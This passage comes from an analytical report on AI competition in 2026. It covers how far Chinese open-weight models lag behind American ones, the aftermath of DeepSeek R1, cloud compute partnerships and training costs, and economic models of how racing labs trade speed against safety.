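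| Epoch AI | October 2026 | Cybersecurity, best open-weight model (GLM-5.3) | 6–7 months |
| Raschka | December 2026 | General capabilities, best open-weight model (Kimi K3.1 Pro) | About 3 months |

The three general estimates are compatible with a lag that hardly changed. Raschka's figure describes a single day, while an average smooths out the timing of releases. The lag on any one day depends heavily on who released a model last, because it grows by a day every day until a better open-weight model appears, then drops suddenly. The two indexes also contain different tests.

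The cybersecurity figure differs because it concerns a narrower skill. Open-weight developers may have concentrated on the general tests that customers look at, or may have less computing power to train models on long hacking exercises. A model three months behind overall can be further behind in cybersecurity, where governments worry most about misuse.

All four estimates leave out models that American companies have not released. If Anthropic's unreleased November model is as strong as its loss curve suggests, Chinese developers are further behind Anthropic's internal models than behind the ones it sells. The measured lag also depends on whether one counts from a model's announcement or its release. OpenAI announced o3 in December 2024 and released it in April 2025, so a developer that later matched o3 looks four months further behind if one counts from the announcement.

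The lag is also measured for open-weight models, so it reflects China's position only indirectly. Raschka estimated that the best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was about six months behind, twice as far as Kimi. China's closed models were not necessarily stronger than its open ones. Alibaba launched a preview of its closed Qwen 3.6 Max on the day Moonshot released K2.6, and the Alibaba model scores slightly lower than K2.6 on Epoch AI's index.

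### What happened after DeepSeek R1

DeepSeek's R1, released on January 20, 2025, is the best-known case of a Chinese release that seemed to hurry American companies. Like OpenAI's o1, it reasoned step by step before answering, and it roughly matched o1 on several mathematics and programming tests. DeepSeek charged $2.19 per million output tokens, compared with $60 for o1. A week after R1's release, Nvidia lost almost $600 billion in market value in one day, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote on X that "we will pull up some releases".

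An action should count as a response only if it differs from what the company had already planned. OpenAI and Google had published some of their plans in December.

| Date in 2025 | Event | Public plan before R1 |
|---|---|---|
| January 23 | Altman promises o3-mini to free users | None |
| January 31 | OpenAI releases o3-mini | End of January |
| February 2 | OpenAI launches its research agent, deep research | None |
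| February 5 | Google makes Gemini 2.0 Flash generally available and previews the cheaper Flash-Lite | January, with more model sizes |
| February 6 | OpenAI shows users more of o3-mini's reasoning | None |
| February 24 | Anthropic releases Claude 3.7 Sonnet | None |
| April 16 | OpenAI releases o3 | Shortly after o3-mini |

OpenAI's o3-mini came soonest after R1 but was not a response to it. Altman had confirmed on January 17, three days before R1, that o3-mini would ship in about two weeks, and it did. Google released slightly later than it had planned. R1 may have led OpenAI to bring other releases forward, but not the full version of o3, which took much longer than the company had indicated. For a time in February, OpenAI planned not to release it separately.

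Deep research and Claude 3.7 Sonnet may have been released early, but neither OpenAI nor Anthropic had published a date to compare with. Altman's promise is the best evidence that any release came early, but he made it on a day when investors were asking whether OpenAI had lost its lead, and he didn't name a product.

The evidence that OpenAI responded to DeepSeek is stronger for price and openness. Three days after R1's release, Altman promised free ChatGPT users a reasoning model, which they had not been able to choose before. OpenAI had hidden most of its models' reasoning, but it began showing more within three weeks of R1, which showed its reasoning in full. OpenAI also priced o3-mini 63% below its predecessor, o1-mini, though that was still twice the price of R1. Part of that cut was probably planned, because OpenAI had advertised o3-mini as a cheap model in December.

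R1 also seems to have changed OpenAI's policy on open weights. On the day o3-mini came out, Altman told Reddit users that he thought the company had been "on the wrong side of history" on this subject. OpenAI announced an open-weight model in March and released gpt-oss-120b in August. Even this fairly clear response to R1 took more than six months.

### Does China force the pace?

OpenAI argued for speed in a March 2025 submission to the White House, writing that DeepSeek showed "that our lead is not wide and is narrowing". If an American company with a three-month lead stops for four months, it will fall behind, and if the company that overtakes it answers to an authoritarian government, the pause will have made the world less safe.

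This assumes that the follower would keep its speed if the leader stopped. A developer that learns from others' papers, or trains on the outputs of their models, would have less to learn from. Once it reached the point where the leader stopped, it would have to make further advances on its own. OpenAI said in January 2025 that it had evidence that DeepSeek had trained on the outputs of OpenAI's models, a practice called *distillation*. Such a follower would be expected to stay a steady distance behind as the frontier moves, which fits the lag of three or four months, but two independent developers moving at the same speed would produce a steady lag too.

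R1 also shows the limits of this reply, because DeepSeek produced a model comparable to o1 about four months after o1's first public version, even though OpenAI had kept its method secret. Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, acknowledged at the time that DeepSeek had independently found some of the same core ideas. If American companies stopped, Chinese ones would probably slow down, but they would not stop.

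Even if the follower doesn't slow down at all, which is the assumption most favourable to speed, a three-month lag leaves some room for delay. OpenAI released Astra 27 days after announcing the pause in its internal work on the model, less than a third of that time. The reason for caution was Astra's ability in cybersecurity, where open-weight models were six to seven months behind. Chinese competition is therefore a reason against long pauses by American companies acting alone, but it does not justify cutting a few weeks of testing.

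The need to stay ahead of China is a better argument for fast research than for early release. The United States can lead in capability without selling each model as soon as it is ready, and selling a model gives competitors outputs to train on and a level of performance to match. A government worried about China might therefore want American companies to develop models quickly and release them slowly. It could also try to slow Chinese developers by restricting their access to chips, although a White House official has accused Moonshot of training K3 on restricted Nvidia chips.

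The risk of losing customers is a stronger reason to release early. Moonshot's K3 approached the performance of Anthropic's and OpenAI's models, and anyone could download it. A company that holds back a better model for six months may lose business to a cheaper model that is nearly as good. Any competitor can create this pressure, wherever it is based.

### China's draft export controls

Beijing may itself slow the release of open-weight models. On October 16, 2026, the commerce ministry proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some that involve models, agents and computing clusters. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that the draft covers putting restricted models on computers abroad but would still let foreigners use them through websites, apps and programming interfaces. The draft exempts technology already public through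 open-source releases or papers and offers simplified licensing for open-source exports. The ministry says that most AI technology will stay freely exportable and that one aim of the controls is to prevent misuse.

The exemption should protect K3, whose weights have been public since July. A new model's weights are not public until the developer releases them, so if the model falls under the final list, Moonshot or DeepSeek would need a licence before release. The open-weight lag would grow by the time the licence takes. Simplified licensing might add days or months, depending on how officials use it. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) adds that exporters of the listed technologies must already register in advance, before the final list takes effect.

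A licence requirement would give the state more power over release dates than its stake of roughly 5% in DeepSeek does. It would also make closed models more attractive to developers, who could sell access abroad without a licence but would need one to let foreigners download the same model. Governments that planned to build on the next Qwen or Kimi, as the UAE did with K2-Think, would need a Chinese official's approval as well as the developer's willingness to release the model.

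## How cloud access lets smaller developers compete

Developers without their own data centres can rent capacity in someone else's. OpenAI and Anthropic both reached the frontier this way, but they also had the largest cloud providers as investors, which most startups do not.

### Ways to get compute

A startup can rent cloud servers by the hour to test an idea without buying hardware, but the servers may not be available when it needs them. The US Federal Trade Commission staff report *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025) cites press accounts from 2023 of developers who waited months for servers with AI chips.

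A developer can avoid the wait by renting a *reserved cluster*, which means committing to a number of chips for months or years at a lower hourly price. Google advertised discounts of around 56% on some of its AI servers for three-year commitments. But the developer has to keep paying even if its own customers leave.

A cloud provider can also invest in a developer that agrees to spend much of the money on the provider's cloud, which FTC staff call "circular spending". In effect, the provider pays for its shares partly with computing time. *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) describes a similar arrangement between Anthropic and the chip company Broadcom. Broadcom will accept up to $42 billion in notes, which are promises to pay later, as rent for chips, and Anthropic can't draw any of that money as cash. The notes normally carry 9% interest,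 which is added to the debt every quarter.

Specialised chip-rental firms such as CoreWeave, Nscale and Lambda have no frontier model to favour, which makes them attractive to a developer that competes with Google. They still have only a minority of the market for the largest customers. By October 2026, Anthropic had committed to buy at least $475 billion of cloud compute (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*). Amazon, Google's parent Alphabet, SpaceXAI and Microsoft account for at least $390 billion of that, which leaves about 18% for everyone else, including Nscale and Lambda.

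Finally, governments can provide chips through *public allocations*, as Korea, Japan and India do. A startup gives up no shares in return, but it can lose the chips even if its model scores best, as happened to Motif in the Korean contest.

### Microsoft and OpenAI, clause by clause

FTC staff studied Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI and Anthropic's partnerships with Amazon and Google. The Microsoft partnership is the oldest, with investment beginning in 2019. Staff read internal documents up to September 2024 but had to black out or anonymise much of what they found, so for some clauses, readers learn only that at least one partnership contained them.

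Microsoft's investment is the best-documented part of its agreement with OpenAI. Microsoft committed $13 billion and had paid $11.9 billion of it by June 2026, according to *OpenAI撑起微软七成AI收入，合作背后竞争升温* (陆, 2026).

When FTC staff wrote their report, the public knew only that OpenAI had promised to spend "billions" on Microsoft's cloud, Azure. In October 2025, Microsoft announced that OpenAI would buy $250 billion of Azure services, about 19 times what Microsoft had committed to invest in OpenAI. The provider is risking less than these sums, however. One of the cloud providers noted internally that if its partner ran out of money, it could rent the same machines to others or use them itself.

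Microsoft was originally OpenAI's exclusive cloud provider. It built a supercomputer for OpenAI's sole use, but OpenAI could not turn to another provider when it wanted more computing power. The FTC report cites an October 2024 article in The Information in which OpenAI's leaders complained that Microsoft was too slow to supply servers. OpenAI has since rented from Oracle and CoreWeave too. In April 2026, Microsoft and OpenAI changed their agreement to let OpenAI offer its models on other platforms. *Microsoft Gives Up Exclusive Rights to OpenAI Models Amid Partnership Reset* (Malik, 2026) reported this concession in July, so it may refer to a second amendment or may just be late.

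Microsoft receives a share of OpenAI's revenue. It took in $24.1 billion from its commercial agreements with OpenAI in the year to June 2026, but that figure combines the revenue share with OpenAI's payments for cloud services. Analysts have asked how much came from each.

*Access to the model* may be the most valuable clause for a provider that wants to build its own. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, said in 2023 that if OpenAI disappeared, "we have all of the rights to continue the innovation". In at least one of the three partnerships, the provider could see the outputs of its partner's models and planned to train its own models on them. OpenAI accused DeepSeek of training on OpenAI's outputs without permission.

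According to the FTC report, at least one developer's contract barred it from releasing a new model through its own service before launching it on its partner's cloud, so the release would have to wait if the partner wasn't ready. The report doesn't identify the developer. The clause is a rare example of a contract term that could delay a model's release, though no public record shows that it ever did.

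### What a training run costs to rent

In a public estimate for the Korean contest, officials put the price of 1,000 B200 chips for six months at $30 million, or roughly $6.80 per chip per hour.

Nvidia rates a B200 at about 2.25 × 10¹⁵ operations per second in the 16-bit arithmetic common in training. If a cluster achieves 40% of that, each chip performs about 3.2 × 10¹⁸ operations an hour, so a training run of 10²⁶ operations needs about 31 million chip-hours. A standard rule of thumb is that training takes six operations per parameter per token, so adapting an open-weight model with 70 billion parameters on 10 billion tokens takes about 4.2 × 10²¹ operations.

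| Job | Operations | Chip-hours | Rental cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Train a new model at the threshold in California's SB 53 | 10²⁶ | 31 million | $210 million |
| Train a new model with one Korean team's whole six-month allocation | 1.4 × 10²⁵ | 4.4 million | $30 million |
| Adapt a 70-billion-parameter open-weight model | 4.2 × 10²¹ | 1,300 | $9,000 |

Almost any startup can afford to adapt a model. Even a hundred failed attempts would cost less than $1 million in chips, though staff and data would cost extra. A startup with good investors or a government's help could afford the $30 million run. The largest run is harder to afford, but a discount like Google's 56% would cut its cost to about $92 million, and Moonshot raised $3.5 billion in a single round. Time is also a constraint, because the largest run would take three and a half years on 1,000 chips, or about four months on 10,000.

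These costs are rough estimates. A lower utilisation rate would raise them, and 8-bit arithmetic, which many developers now use for part of their training, would lower them. In either case, adapting a model would still cost thousands of times less than training a frontier model from scratch.

### Cheaper capability

A 10²⁶ run also uses more compute than most of the 2026 Claude models needed, in many cases considerably more, according to Kaplan. backslashN (2026) pointed out in *backslashN's Shortform* that the count includes reinforcement learning. Vladimir Nesov replied that the strongest models, Mythos and Fable, could still have needed larger runs, since the statement covers only "most" models.

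Even so, the final training run for most of the 2026 Claude models would have cost less than $210 million at the Korean price, which is surprisingly low. In April 2024, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, expected the cost of training a model to approach $5 billion or $10 billion in 2025 and 2026. He may have been counting more than the final run, but a gap this wide suggests that training became much more efficient than expected.

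According to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), McCandlish said Anthropic believes it trains more efficiently than its peers. This efficiency comes from better algorithms, which limits how much it helps a newcomer. A startup that doesn't know Anthropic's methods would need more compute to build an equally good model. To train as efficiently, it would have to rediscover the methods, hire people who know them or wait for someone to publish them.

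Running a model is also getting cheaper. Epoch AI estimated in September 2026, in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score has been falling about 13-fold a year. The cost of scoring 75% on one PhD-level science test fell much faster than average, from about 30 cents a question in January 2025 to 0.04 cents within 18 months, a 750-fold drop. These are the costs of using models, so the decline helps startups that build products on other companies' models more than those that train their own. A startup can also use the cheaper models to generate training data, but if it only matches last year's performance at a thirteenth of the cost, it is still a year behind.

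### Experiments and customers

It has become more expensive to lead in AI development but cheaper to follow. Anthropic spent $433 million on compute and infrastructure in 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* by Josh You of Epoch AI. OpenAI's spending has been tripling each year.

Most of Anthropic's spending pays for research. Kahn reports that in the first half of 2026 the company spent $9.7 billion on compute and infrastructure for research and development, and $2.4 billion on serving customers. But *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) puts all compute spending in the second quarter at $5.6 billion. If both accounts are right, Anthropic's spending fell between the first quarter and the second, which is unlikely for a company growing this fast. Perhaps the $9.7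 billion includes the cost of serving customers, in which case research took about $7.3 billion, still three-quarters of the total.

A 10²⁶ run at the Korean price would cost only 2% or 3% of that research budget. Much of the rest presumably pays for experiments, including many that fail. A startup that can afford the final run may therefore still be unable to afford the experiments needed to design it. It can avoid some of them by copying published methods, as Chinese developers and the Korean teams do, but copying is more useful for staying close to the leading developers than for overtaking them.

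Developers can cover the cost of serving users by charging for usage. Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 was $16.3 billion, nearly seven times the reported cost of serving its customers. But a developer has to reserve chips before it knows how many customers will come. A startup can avoid this by publishing its weights and letting cloud providers serve the model, as Moonshot does with K3, though it then has to share the revenue.

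### Who reached the frontier, and who paid

OpenAI and Anthropic are the clearest cases of startups that reached the frontier on rented compute. Microsoft was OpenAI's main cloud backer for years, and in February 2026 Amazon announced a $50 billion investment in OpenAI. Amazon had put $8 billion into Anthropic before 2026, added $5 billion in April 2026, and may add up to $20 billion more. Google and Microsoft also own shares in Anthropic.

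The other startups near the frontier fit the pattern less well. xAI owned most of its compute, DeepSeek long relied on its founder's money, and Moonshot had many investors besides Alibaba, whose chips it can use.

Investment from a cloud provider doesn't guarantee success either. Microsoft also invested in the French startup Mistral, but by August 2026 no European model had matched Motif's score, let alone the scores of the leading American models.

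Cloud access has considerably widened competition at the top, but only for a few companies. Without it, OpenAI and Anthropic would have had to build data centres before they had much revenue, or sell themselves to a company that already had them. Instead they overtook most of the companies that own data centres. However, they did not do so on an ordinary customer's terms. FTC staff found that some discounts for partners were significantly larger than certain advertised ones. At least one company in the study believed that only a few developers could scale past the best models of the time.

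A partnership can also remove a competitor. Executives at one cloud provider agreed that it made no sense to "double-spend" on generative AI when they had already invested in a developer. The startup may therefore have temporarily replaced a large corporation's own effort instead of adding to it. Sweezy (2026) reported in *Microsoft Reduces OpenAI Dependency With In-House Frontier Models* that a revised deal left Microsoft free to compete with OpenAI directly. By June 2026 Microsoft had released seven models of its own, including models for coding, image editing and speech.

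It is harder to establish whether the partnerships make compute scarcer for everyone else. FTC staff wrote in their report that this was something to watch, since a provider with a favoured partner might limit other developers' access to chips. They did not report that any provider had done so, and they described their work as neither a legal nor an economic analysis. The law firm Troutman's *Cloud and Competition Policy* (2025) considers the report's significance uncertain under the Trump administration, which took office days after the report was published. Scarcity doesn't require bad intent, because a smaller startup can't rent chips at any price once Anthropic has reserved them for years ahead.

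### Suppliers that are also rivals

Anthropic's prospectus for its stock-market listing describes its relations with Amazon, Google and Microsoft as "multifaceted and complex". All three supply Anthropic with compute, own part of it, buy its models and sell competing ones. Forlini reports that the prospectus warns investors the suppliers could put their own need for compute first and could learn enough about Anthropic's business to compete with it better.

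FTC staff found evidence that cloud providers get information from their AI partners that could help them compete with those partners. One provider could see its partner's weekly revenue trends, and one likened its partnership to a crystal ball for seeing what infrastructure AI would need in the coming years. Another called its partnership a "bridge" until its own model could compete. If this information helps a cloud provider catch up, the startup would face a closer rival and have more reason to hurry.

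The first danger, that cloud suppliers will withhold computing power from developers, seems smaller because they would lose a great deal of money by doing this to their best customers. *Bigger than Bing or Xbox* (Bishop, 2026) reports that OpenAI brought Microsoft $10 billion in the quarter to September 2026, about 11% of Microsoft's revenue and more than it made from Xbox. Amazon's profit for the second quarter of 2026 included $53.4 billion of pre-tax non-operating income, mostly from its stake in Anthropic. When Google loses a customer to Claude, it can still earn something from the chips that run Claude.

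The suppliers have little formal control over Anthropic. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), its strategic business partners mainly hold non-voting shares, while a company owned by the founders has 50.1% of the votes on most matters. Amazon has agreed to limit its stake to 12%. A supplier that wanted to influence Anthropic would therefore have to do so through the chips or money it provides.

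Anthropic reduces this risk by using many suppliers. Its software can divide work among chips from Amazon, Google, Nvidia and AMD, although few small startups could match the "years of significant investment" this took. It also rents from SpaceX, another rival, in deals worth up to $120.5 billion through 2029. It has begun to lease data centres that outside partners will run for it, and the rent of $125.2 billion over five years shows that it is no longer a small developer.

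### Fixed bills and the pressure to sell

Long-term cloud commitments give a developer a reason to keep releasing models. By November 2026, Anthropic owed Google, Amazon and Microsoft at least $276.2 billion over the coming years, whether or not it used the capacity (Sean, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds*). If it spends less with Google than it promised, it must pay the difference, according to an earlier draft of the prospectus (Dina, 2026, *'We must pay Google the difference'*). In June, contracts committed Anthropic's own customers to only about $10.8 billion of future purchases, and many could leave at short notice.

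Anthropic acknowledges in its prospectus that it must "expand revenue rapidly" to meet these commitments. Google, one of its investors, can add to the pressure because it may make $30 billion of its funding depend on revenue targets. Anthropic blacked out the targets in the public version of the contract, so outsiders can't tell whether missing one by a few weeks would matter.

The pressure probably affects how often Anthropic releases models more than when it releases any one of them. Spread over seven to ten years, the $276 billion comes to $2.3 billion to $3.3 billion a month. Anthropic's revenue averaged $3.9 billion a month in the second quarter, and most of it would continue through a short delay because customers would keep using the existing models. A year's delay would be much more dangerous, especially if a rival released a better model during it. The commitments also have not forced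 Anthropic to sell every model it has. In early December, it still had not released a model that it had trained by August.

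## What formal models of the race predict

Economists and philosophers have built mathematical models of AI races, in which each developer does what is best for itself given what its rivals do. These models can show which assumptions produce a dangerous race and how much a rule or a pledge would achieve if those assumptions held, but they can't show how fast real companies move. Almost all of them deal with how fast developers work or how careful they are about safety, and hardly any include a release date.

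### A race with a single winner

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a randomly assigned capability c between 0 and µ, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest c − s finishes first, so taking precautions reduces a team's chance of winning. The winner's AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e measures the hostility between teams.

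Suppose no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. A team that cuts its safety by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/µ. Winning is worth se more than losing, so the team's expected gain is εse/µ. But with n teams, it already had a 1/n chance of winning, and if it wins, the cut makes disaster more likely by ε, so its expected loss is ε/n. In equilibrium, where no team can gain by changing its choice alone, the gain equals the loss, which gives a safety level of s = µ/(en), up to a maximum of 1.

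Extra teams make this race more dangerous. A team with many rivals will probably lose no matter what it does, so it has less reason to keep its own AI safe.

Knowing more about capabilities can also raise the danger. When every team knows everyone's capability, the leader chooses a level of safety equal to its lead over the second team divided by e, so two evenly matched teams take almost no precautions. The formulas give the following chances of disaster when µ is 2 and e is 1.

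| What the teams know | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% |
| Only their own | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's | 42% | 67% |

Extra teams make the race safer, however, if teams know only their own capability and capability matters much more than risk-taking. With µ at 10, going from two teams to five lowers the chance of disaster from 1.3% to 0.5%, because only weak teams take risks in this case and the best of five teams is rarely weak.

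The model supports the claim that competition cuts safety work, but it doesn't include time, so it can't be used to predict whether the AI arrives in two years or ten. It also assumes that the slightest advantage guarantees victory, which is hard to believe of an industry where customers can switch to a later AI system.

Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, dropped the winner-take-all assumption in a model of states racing to adopt a dangerous military technology. A small lead improves a state's odds of winning but doesn't guarantee victory, and the race is usually more dangerous the more such a lead helps. States that learn about each other's capabilities may find that they are close and compete harder, or that they are far apart and relax. Public information about capabilities is usually less risky than private information.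 The earlier warning about information therefore seems to depend heavily on the winner-take-all assumption.

### Adding compute and time

Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, put a clock into the race. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, follows labs through a "takeoff period", which begins with a model that automates machine learning engineering and ends with one that surpasses human scientists in every field. Each lab divides its compute among customers, safety research and capability research. Capability F rises from 0 to 1 over the period, at this speed:

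dF/dt = φ(F) × √(xK)

Here K is the lab's compute, which doubles every six months, and x is the share that goes to capability research. The term φ(F) is research productivity, which rises tenfold during takeoff because better models help build their successors. Because of the square root, quadrupling research compute only doubles the speed.

Hazard is the chance per month of a catastrophe, given that none has happened yet:

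hazard = [h(F) + k(F) × dF/dt] × e^(−S)

The first term in the brackets is the danger of having a model of a given capability in use. The second is the danger of training a stronger one, and it grows with the speed of progress. S is the stock of safety knowledge, which reduces both. In Gan's baseline, a year of safety research cuts the hazard at every later capability level by 64%. The probability of catastrophe is 1 − e^(−H), where H is the total hazard over the whole period.

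A slower lab reaches each level of capability with more safety knowledge, but it also spends more months at that level. Slowing down helps only if the added knowledge reduces danger more than the added time increases it. In Gan's calibration, if safety research produced no knowledge, slowing down would increase the danger at any speed, and even labs acting together would choose not to do it. The model's case for delay therefore depends on safety research making progress while capabilities are held back.

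Cutting research delays the end of takeoff by less than one might expect. If x is the research share in percent and T is the length of takeoff in months, Gan's arrival formula becomes:

2^(T/12) = 1 + √(50/x) × (2^1.5 − 1)

At a research share of 50%, this gives a takeoff of 18 months. At 25%, the square root is 1.414 and the right-hand side is 3.59, so takeoff lasts 22.1 months. Halving the research share therefore lengthens takeoff by only about four months. Half the compute gives 71% of the speed, which by itself would stretch 18 months to about 25. The growth of compute offsets part of that delay, because a lab that reaches each stage later has more chips by then.

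### What a racing lab gains from a month

At the end of takeoff, every surviving lab has some value, and one of them also wins a commercial prize worth half of the industry's total value. Arriving early improves a lab's odds of winning the prize. A lab one year ahead of two rivals that are level with each other wins with a probability of 55%. A catastrophe caused by any lab destroys the value of all of them.

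If one rule makes all the labs wait a month, someone still wins the prize, so the industry loses only a month's discounting, which Gan sets at 0.25%. The labs should therefore accept the delay if it lowers the total hazard by at least that much.

A lab choosing alone has two further reasons not to delay. It considers the harm its speed does to its own value but ignores the harm to its two rivals, which Gan calls the hazard externality. It also loses ground in the contest if it waits. With three labs, a racing lab therefore requires a hazard reduction of about 8.3% to accept a month's delay, made up of 0.25% for discounting, 0.5% for the externality and 7.5% for the contest. This is 33 times the reduction that labs under a common rule require.

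| Scenario | Compute for capability research | Takeoff | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three labs racing | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Three labs, prize does not depend on speed | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |
| Common rule, delay of at most 12 months | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |

The 18 months and the 75% are inputs that Gan took from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a group that writes AI scenarios. Gan then adjusted the contest until three labs would choose to spend half their compute on research. The model therefore shows how strongly the prize would have to depend on speed to explain an 18-month takeoff, and what a common rule would do under the same assumptions. It doesn't show that competition produces such a takeoff. The 69 months and the 6% follow from the inputs, so they aren't forecasts either.

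The common rule in the table is also rather extreme. It leaves about 1/1,700 of the labs' compute for capability research, and it takes nearly six years. The version with a 12-month limit is closer to what a government might impose, and it lowers the risk by 28 percentage points instead of 69.

In Gan's model, the share of the danger attributed to the contest depends on whether the contest or the hazard externality is removed first. Removing the contest first eliminates 91% of the gap between racing and a common rule. If the hazard externality is removed first, the contest accounts for only 39% of the gap. The average of the two figures is 65%, but it falls to 44% if the catastrophe probability at full speed is 25% instead of 75%.

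Below about 12%, the fit fails altogether. Surveys of AI researchers give medians of 5% to 10%, according to Gan, although these are for AI in general and not for a rapid takeoff. At such levels, discounting and the externality would be enough to push labs past the 50% share, even without a contest. Labs choosing alone still go faster than labs bound by one rule under all of these changes, but under some of them the prize is no longer the main reason.

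The model's largest omission is revenue. Its labs earn nothing from customers before the end of takeoff, so in some scenarios they stop serving them. Anthropic, which owes its cloud suppliers hundreds of billions of dollars, could not do that. Having to serve customers would take compute away from research, but it would also reward a company for releasing AI models during takeoff. The model can't show which effect is larger, and it doesn't cover how soon a finished AI model goes on sale.

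### More labs

In Gan's model, more competitors mean a faster race. With two labs, each devotes 11% of its compute to research, and the race takes 27.7 months, with a 53% chance of catastrophe. With four labs, each devotes 95%, the most the model allows, and the race takes 14.6 months, with an 81% chance of catastrophe. With each additional lab, every lab has one more rival to win the prize from and counts a smaller share of the harm as its own.

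This calculation assumes that each new lab brings its own compute but that the industry's total hazard stays the same at any given research share. If each lab instead adds its own hazard, labs may spend less on research as their number grows. In the cases Gan calculated, total risk still rises as the number of labs increases from one to five.

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models a fixed pool of resources divided among competing firms, each of which can spend its share on speed or safety. In the model, having more firms shifts spending toward speed, so artificial general intelligence (AGI) arrives sooner and is more likely to end in disaster. Above a critical number of firms, they keep racing even though each expects AGI to do it more harm than good. A firm that dropped out would give up its chance of winning but still suffer any disaster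 its rivals caused.

In this model, giving each firm more money always brings AGI sooner, but the effect on safety depends on the number of firms. According to the Harris School of Public Policy, where two of the three economists work, when few firms compete, extra resources can let them spend more on both safety and capability (2026). Limiting compute would then be the wrong policy for a concentrated industry, even though it would slow development.

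Polborn's earlier model, in *Competitively Irresponsible* (2025), gives a different result. The danger comes from having at least two competitors, and adding more makes them less reckless. Theory therefore gives fairly strong reasons to expect two rivals to be more dangerous than one developer, but weaker reasons to expect five to be more dangerous than three. This matters for judging the effect of cloud providers, whose chips helped OpenAI and Anthropic join a contest among large corporations. If Gan is right, the entry of those two companies made the race considerably faster, but if Polborn's earlier model fits better, most of the danger arose once there were two serious competitors.

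### Full openness

In Gan's model, if every lab published its capability findings immediately, labs would voluntarily slow to the pace they would keep under the common rule. No lab could get ahead, so the contest would disappear. Each lab's research would also advance the whole industry and increase the danger, so a lab that sped up would add risk without gaining an advantage over its rivals. Labs would devote 0.06% of compute to research, compared with 0.33% if the contest were removed but each lab kept its own findings.

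In practice, labs are far less open than this. A lab that delays publication has a head start until it publishes, and a lab that keeps some of its research secret has a reason to do more of it. Open-weight releases such as Kimi K3 give rivals a finished model but not necessarily the methods that produced it. Anthropic has redacted evidence about its research for fear of helping competitors. Gan's result is useful mainly because it identifies the private head start as a cause of speed. It gives little reason to think that publishing weights a few months late would slow anyone down.

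This version of the model leaves out foreign developers, who would also benefit from publication. A country that published its research to slow its own companies could therefore speed up foreign companies.

### One lab's restraint, and the accord

When one of Gan's three labs cuts its research to the common-rule level, the other two slow from 50% to 35%. The arrival formula puts their takeoff at about 20 months, only two months longer than before. The probability of catastrophe falls from 75% to 57%, about 27% of the reduction the same limit would achieve if it bound all three. If one lab makes a more modest cut, to 10%, the risk falls to 68%. A common limit of 10% would lower it to 52%, so the lab alone achieves about 30% of the reduction, only slightly more than with the stricter cut.

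Still, 18 percentage points would be a lot for one company to achieve. The main objection to acting alone is that the company would have almost no chance of winning the prize, because a lab at 0.06% needs 69 months while its rivals need 20.

In Gan's model, rivals may not slow down at all in response to small steps by one lab. They slow down if the prize is large compared with the rest of a lab's value and speed up if it is small. The model's baseline lies exactly on the boundary between the two, where rivals don't react. In the more hopeful model of Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, a firm that can credibly commit to caution leads its competitors to become more cautious too, and all of them may benefit. This result depends heavily on credibility, because a promise that a company can drop when a rival gets close should not change that rival's plans.

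Gan also applied the model to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement on safety controls and audits that six companies signed in September 2026. The accord sets no limit on speed, so in the model it doesn't slow the race. If it led every lab to spend 25% of its compute on safety instead of 5%, and the labs put all the rest into capability research, takeoff would take about 16 months instead of 18, but the probability of catastrophe would fall from 75% to 53.6%. The same safety share combined with a common rule on research would lower that probability to 4.1%.

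The conclusion about speed follows almost directly from the set-up, because a lab's pace depends only on its research share, which the accord does not restrict. In practice, an auditor who finds a serious fault might delay a model by weeks, but the equations leave out such delays. The safety estimate is more informative, as it suggests that safety requirements can reduce risk substantially even while they make labs race faster, and that the faster race offsets part of the reduction.

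### When rivals can respond

In Gan's model, each lab sets its research share once, for the whole takeoff period. Rivals therefore cannot react when a lab breaks a pledge, which is one reason voluntary pledges fail in the model.

*Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can change their development speed at any time, from zero (a pause) to one (racing). A safety threshold rises at a fixed speed g, between zero and one. There is no danger while the leading firm's capability is at or below the threshold. Above it, both firms face a shared risk of disaster that tends to grow with the distance from the threshold, and a disaster ends both firms' profits. *Pacing* here means developing no faster than safety allows.

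A firm's profit rises at rate α with its own capability and falls at the smaller rate β with its rival's. If both firms race instead of pacing, each firm's profit grows faster by (1 − g)(α − β). If the hazard of racing is below this threshold, racing is worth the risk for both, and pacing cannot last. If one firm races instead of pacing while its rival's speed stays the same, its profit grows faster by a larger amount, (1 − g)α. If the hazard is above this second threshold, racing is not worth the risk even against a rival that never slows down, so mutual racing cannot last.

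Between the two thresholds, either outcome is possible. In one of the paper's examples, α is 2, β is 1, the hazard is 0.9 and safety advances at half of full speed, so the thresholds are 0.5 and 1. Two firms that start level and pace forever each get a payoff of 0.40, while two that race get about 0.34. But if its rival always races, a firm with a small lead gets 0.345 by racing too and 0.340 by slowing down until the rival catches up. Both firms would be better off pacing, but each will race if it expects the other to.

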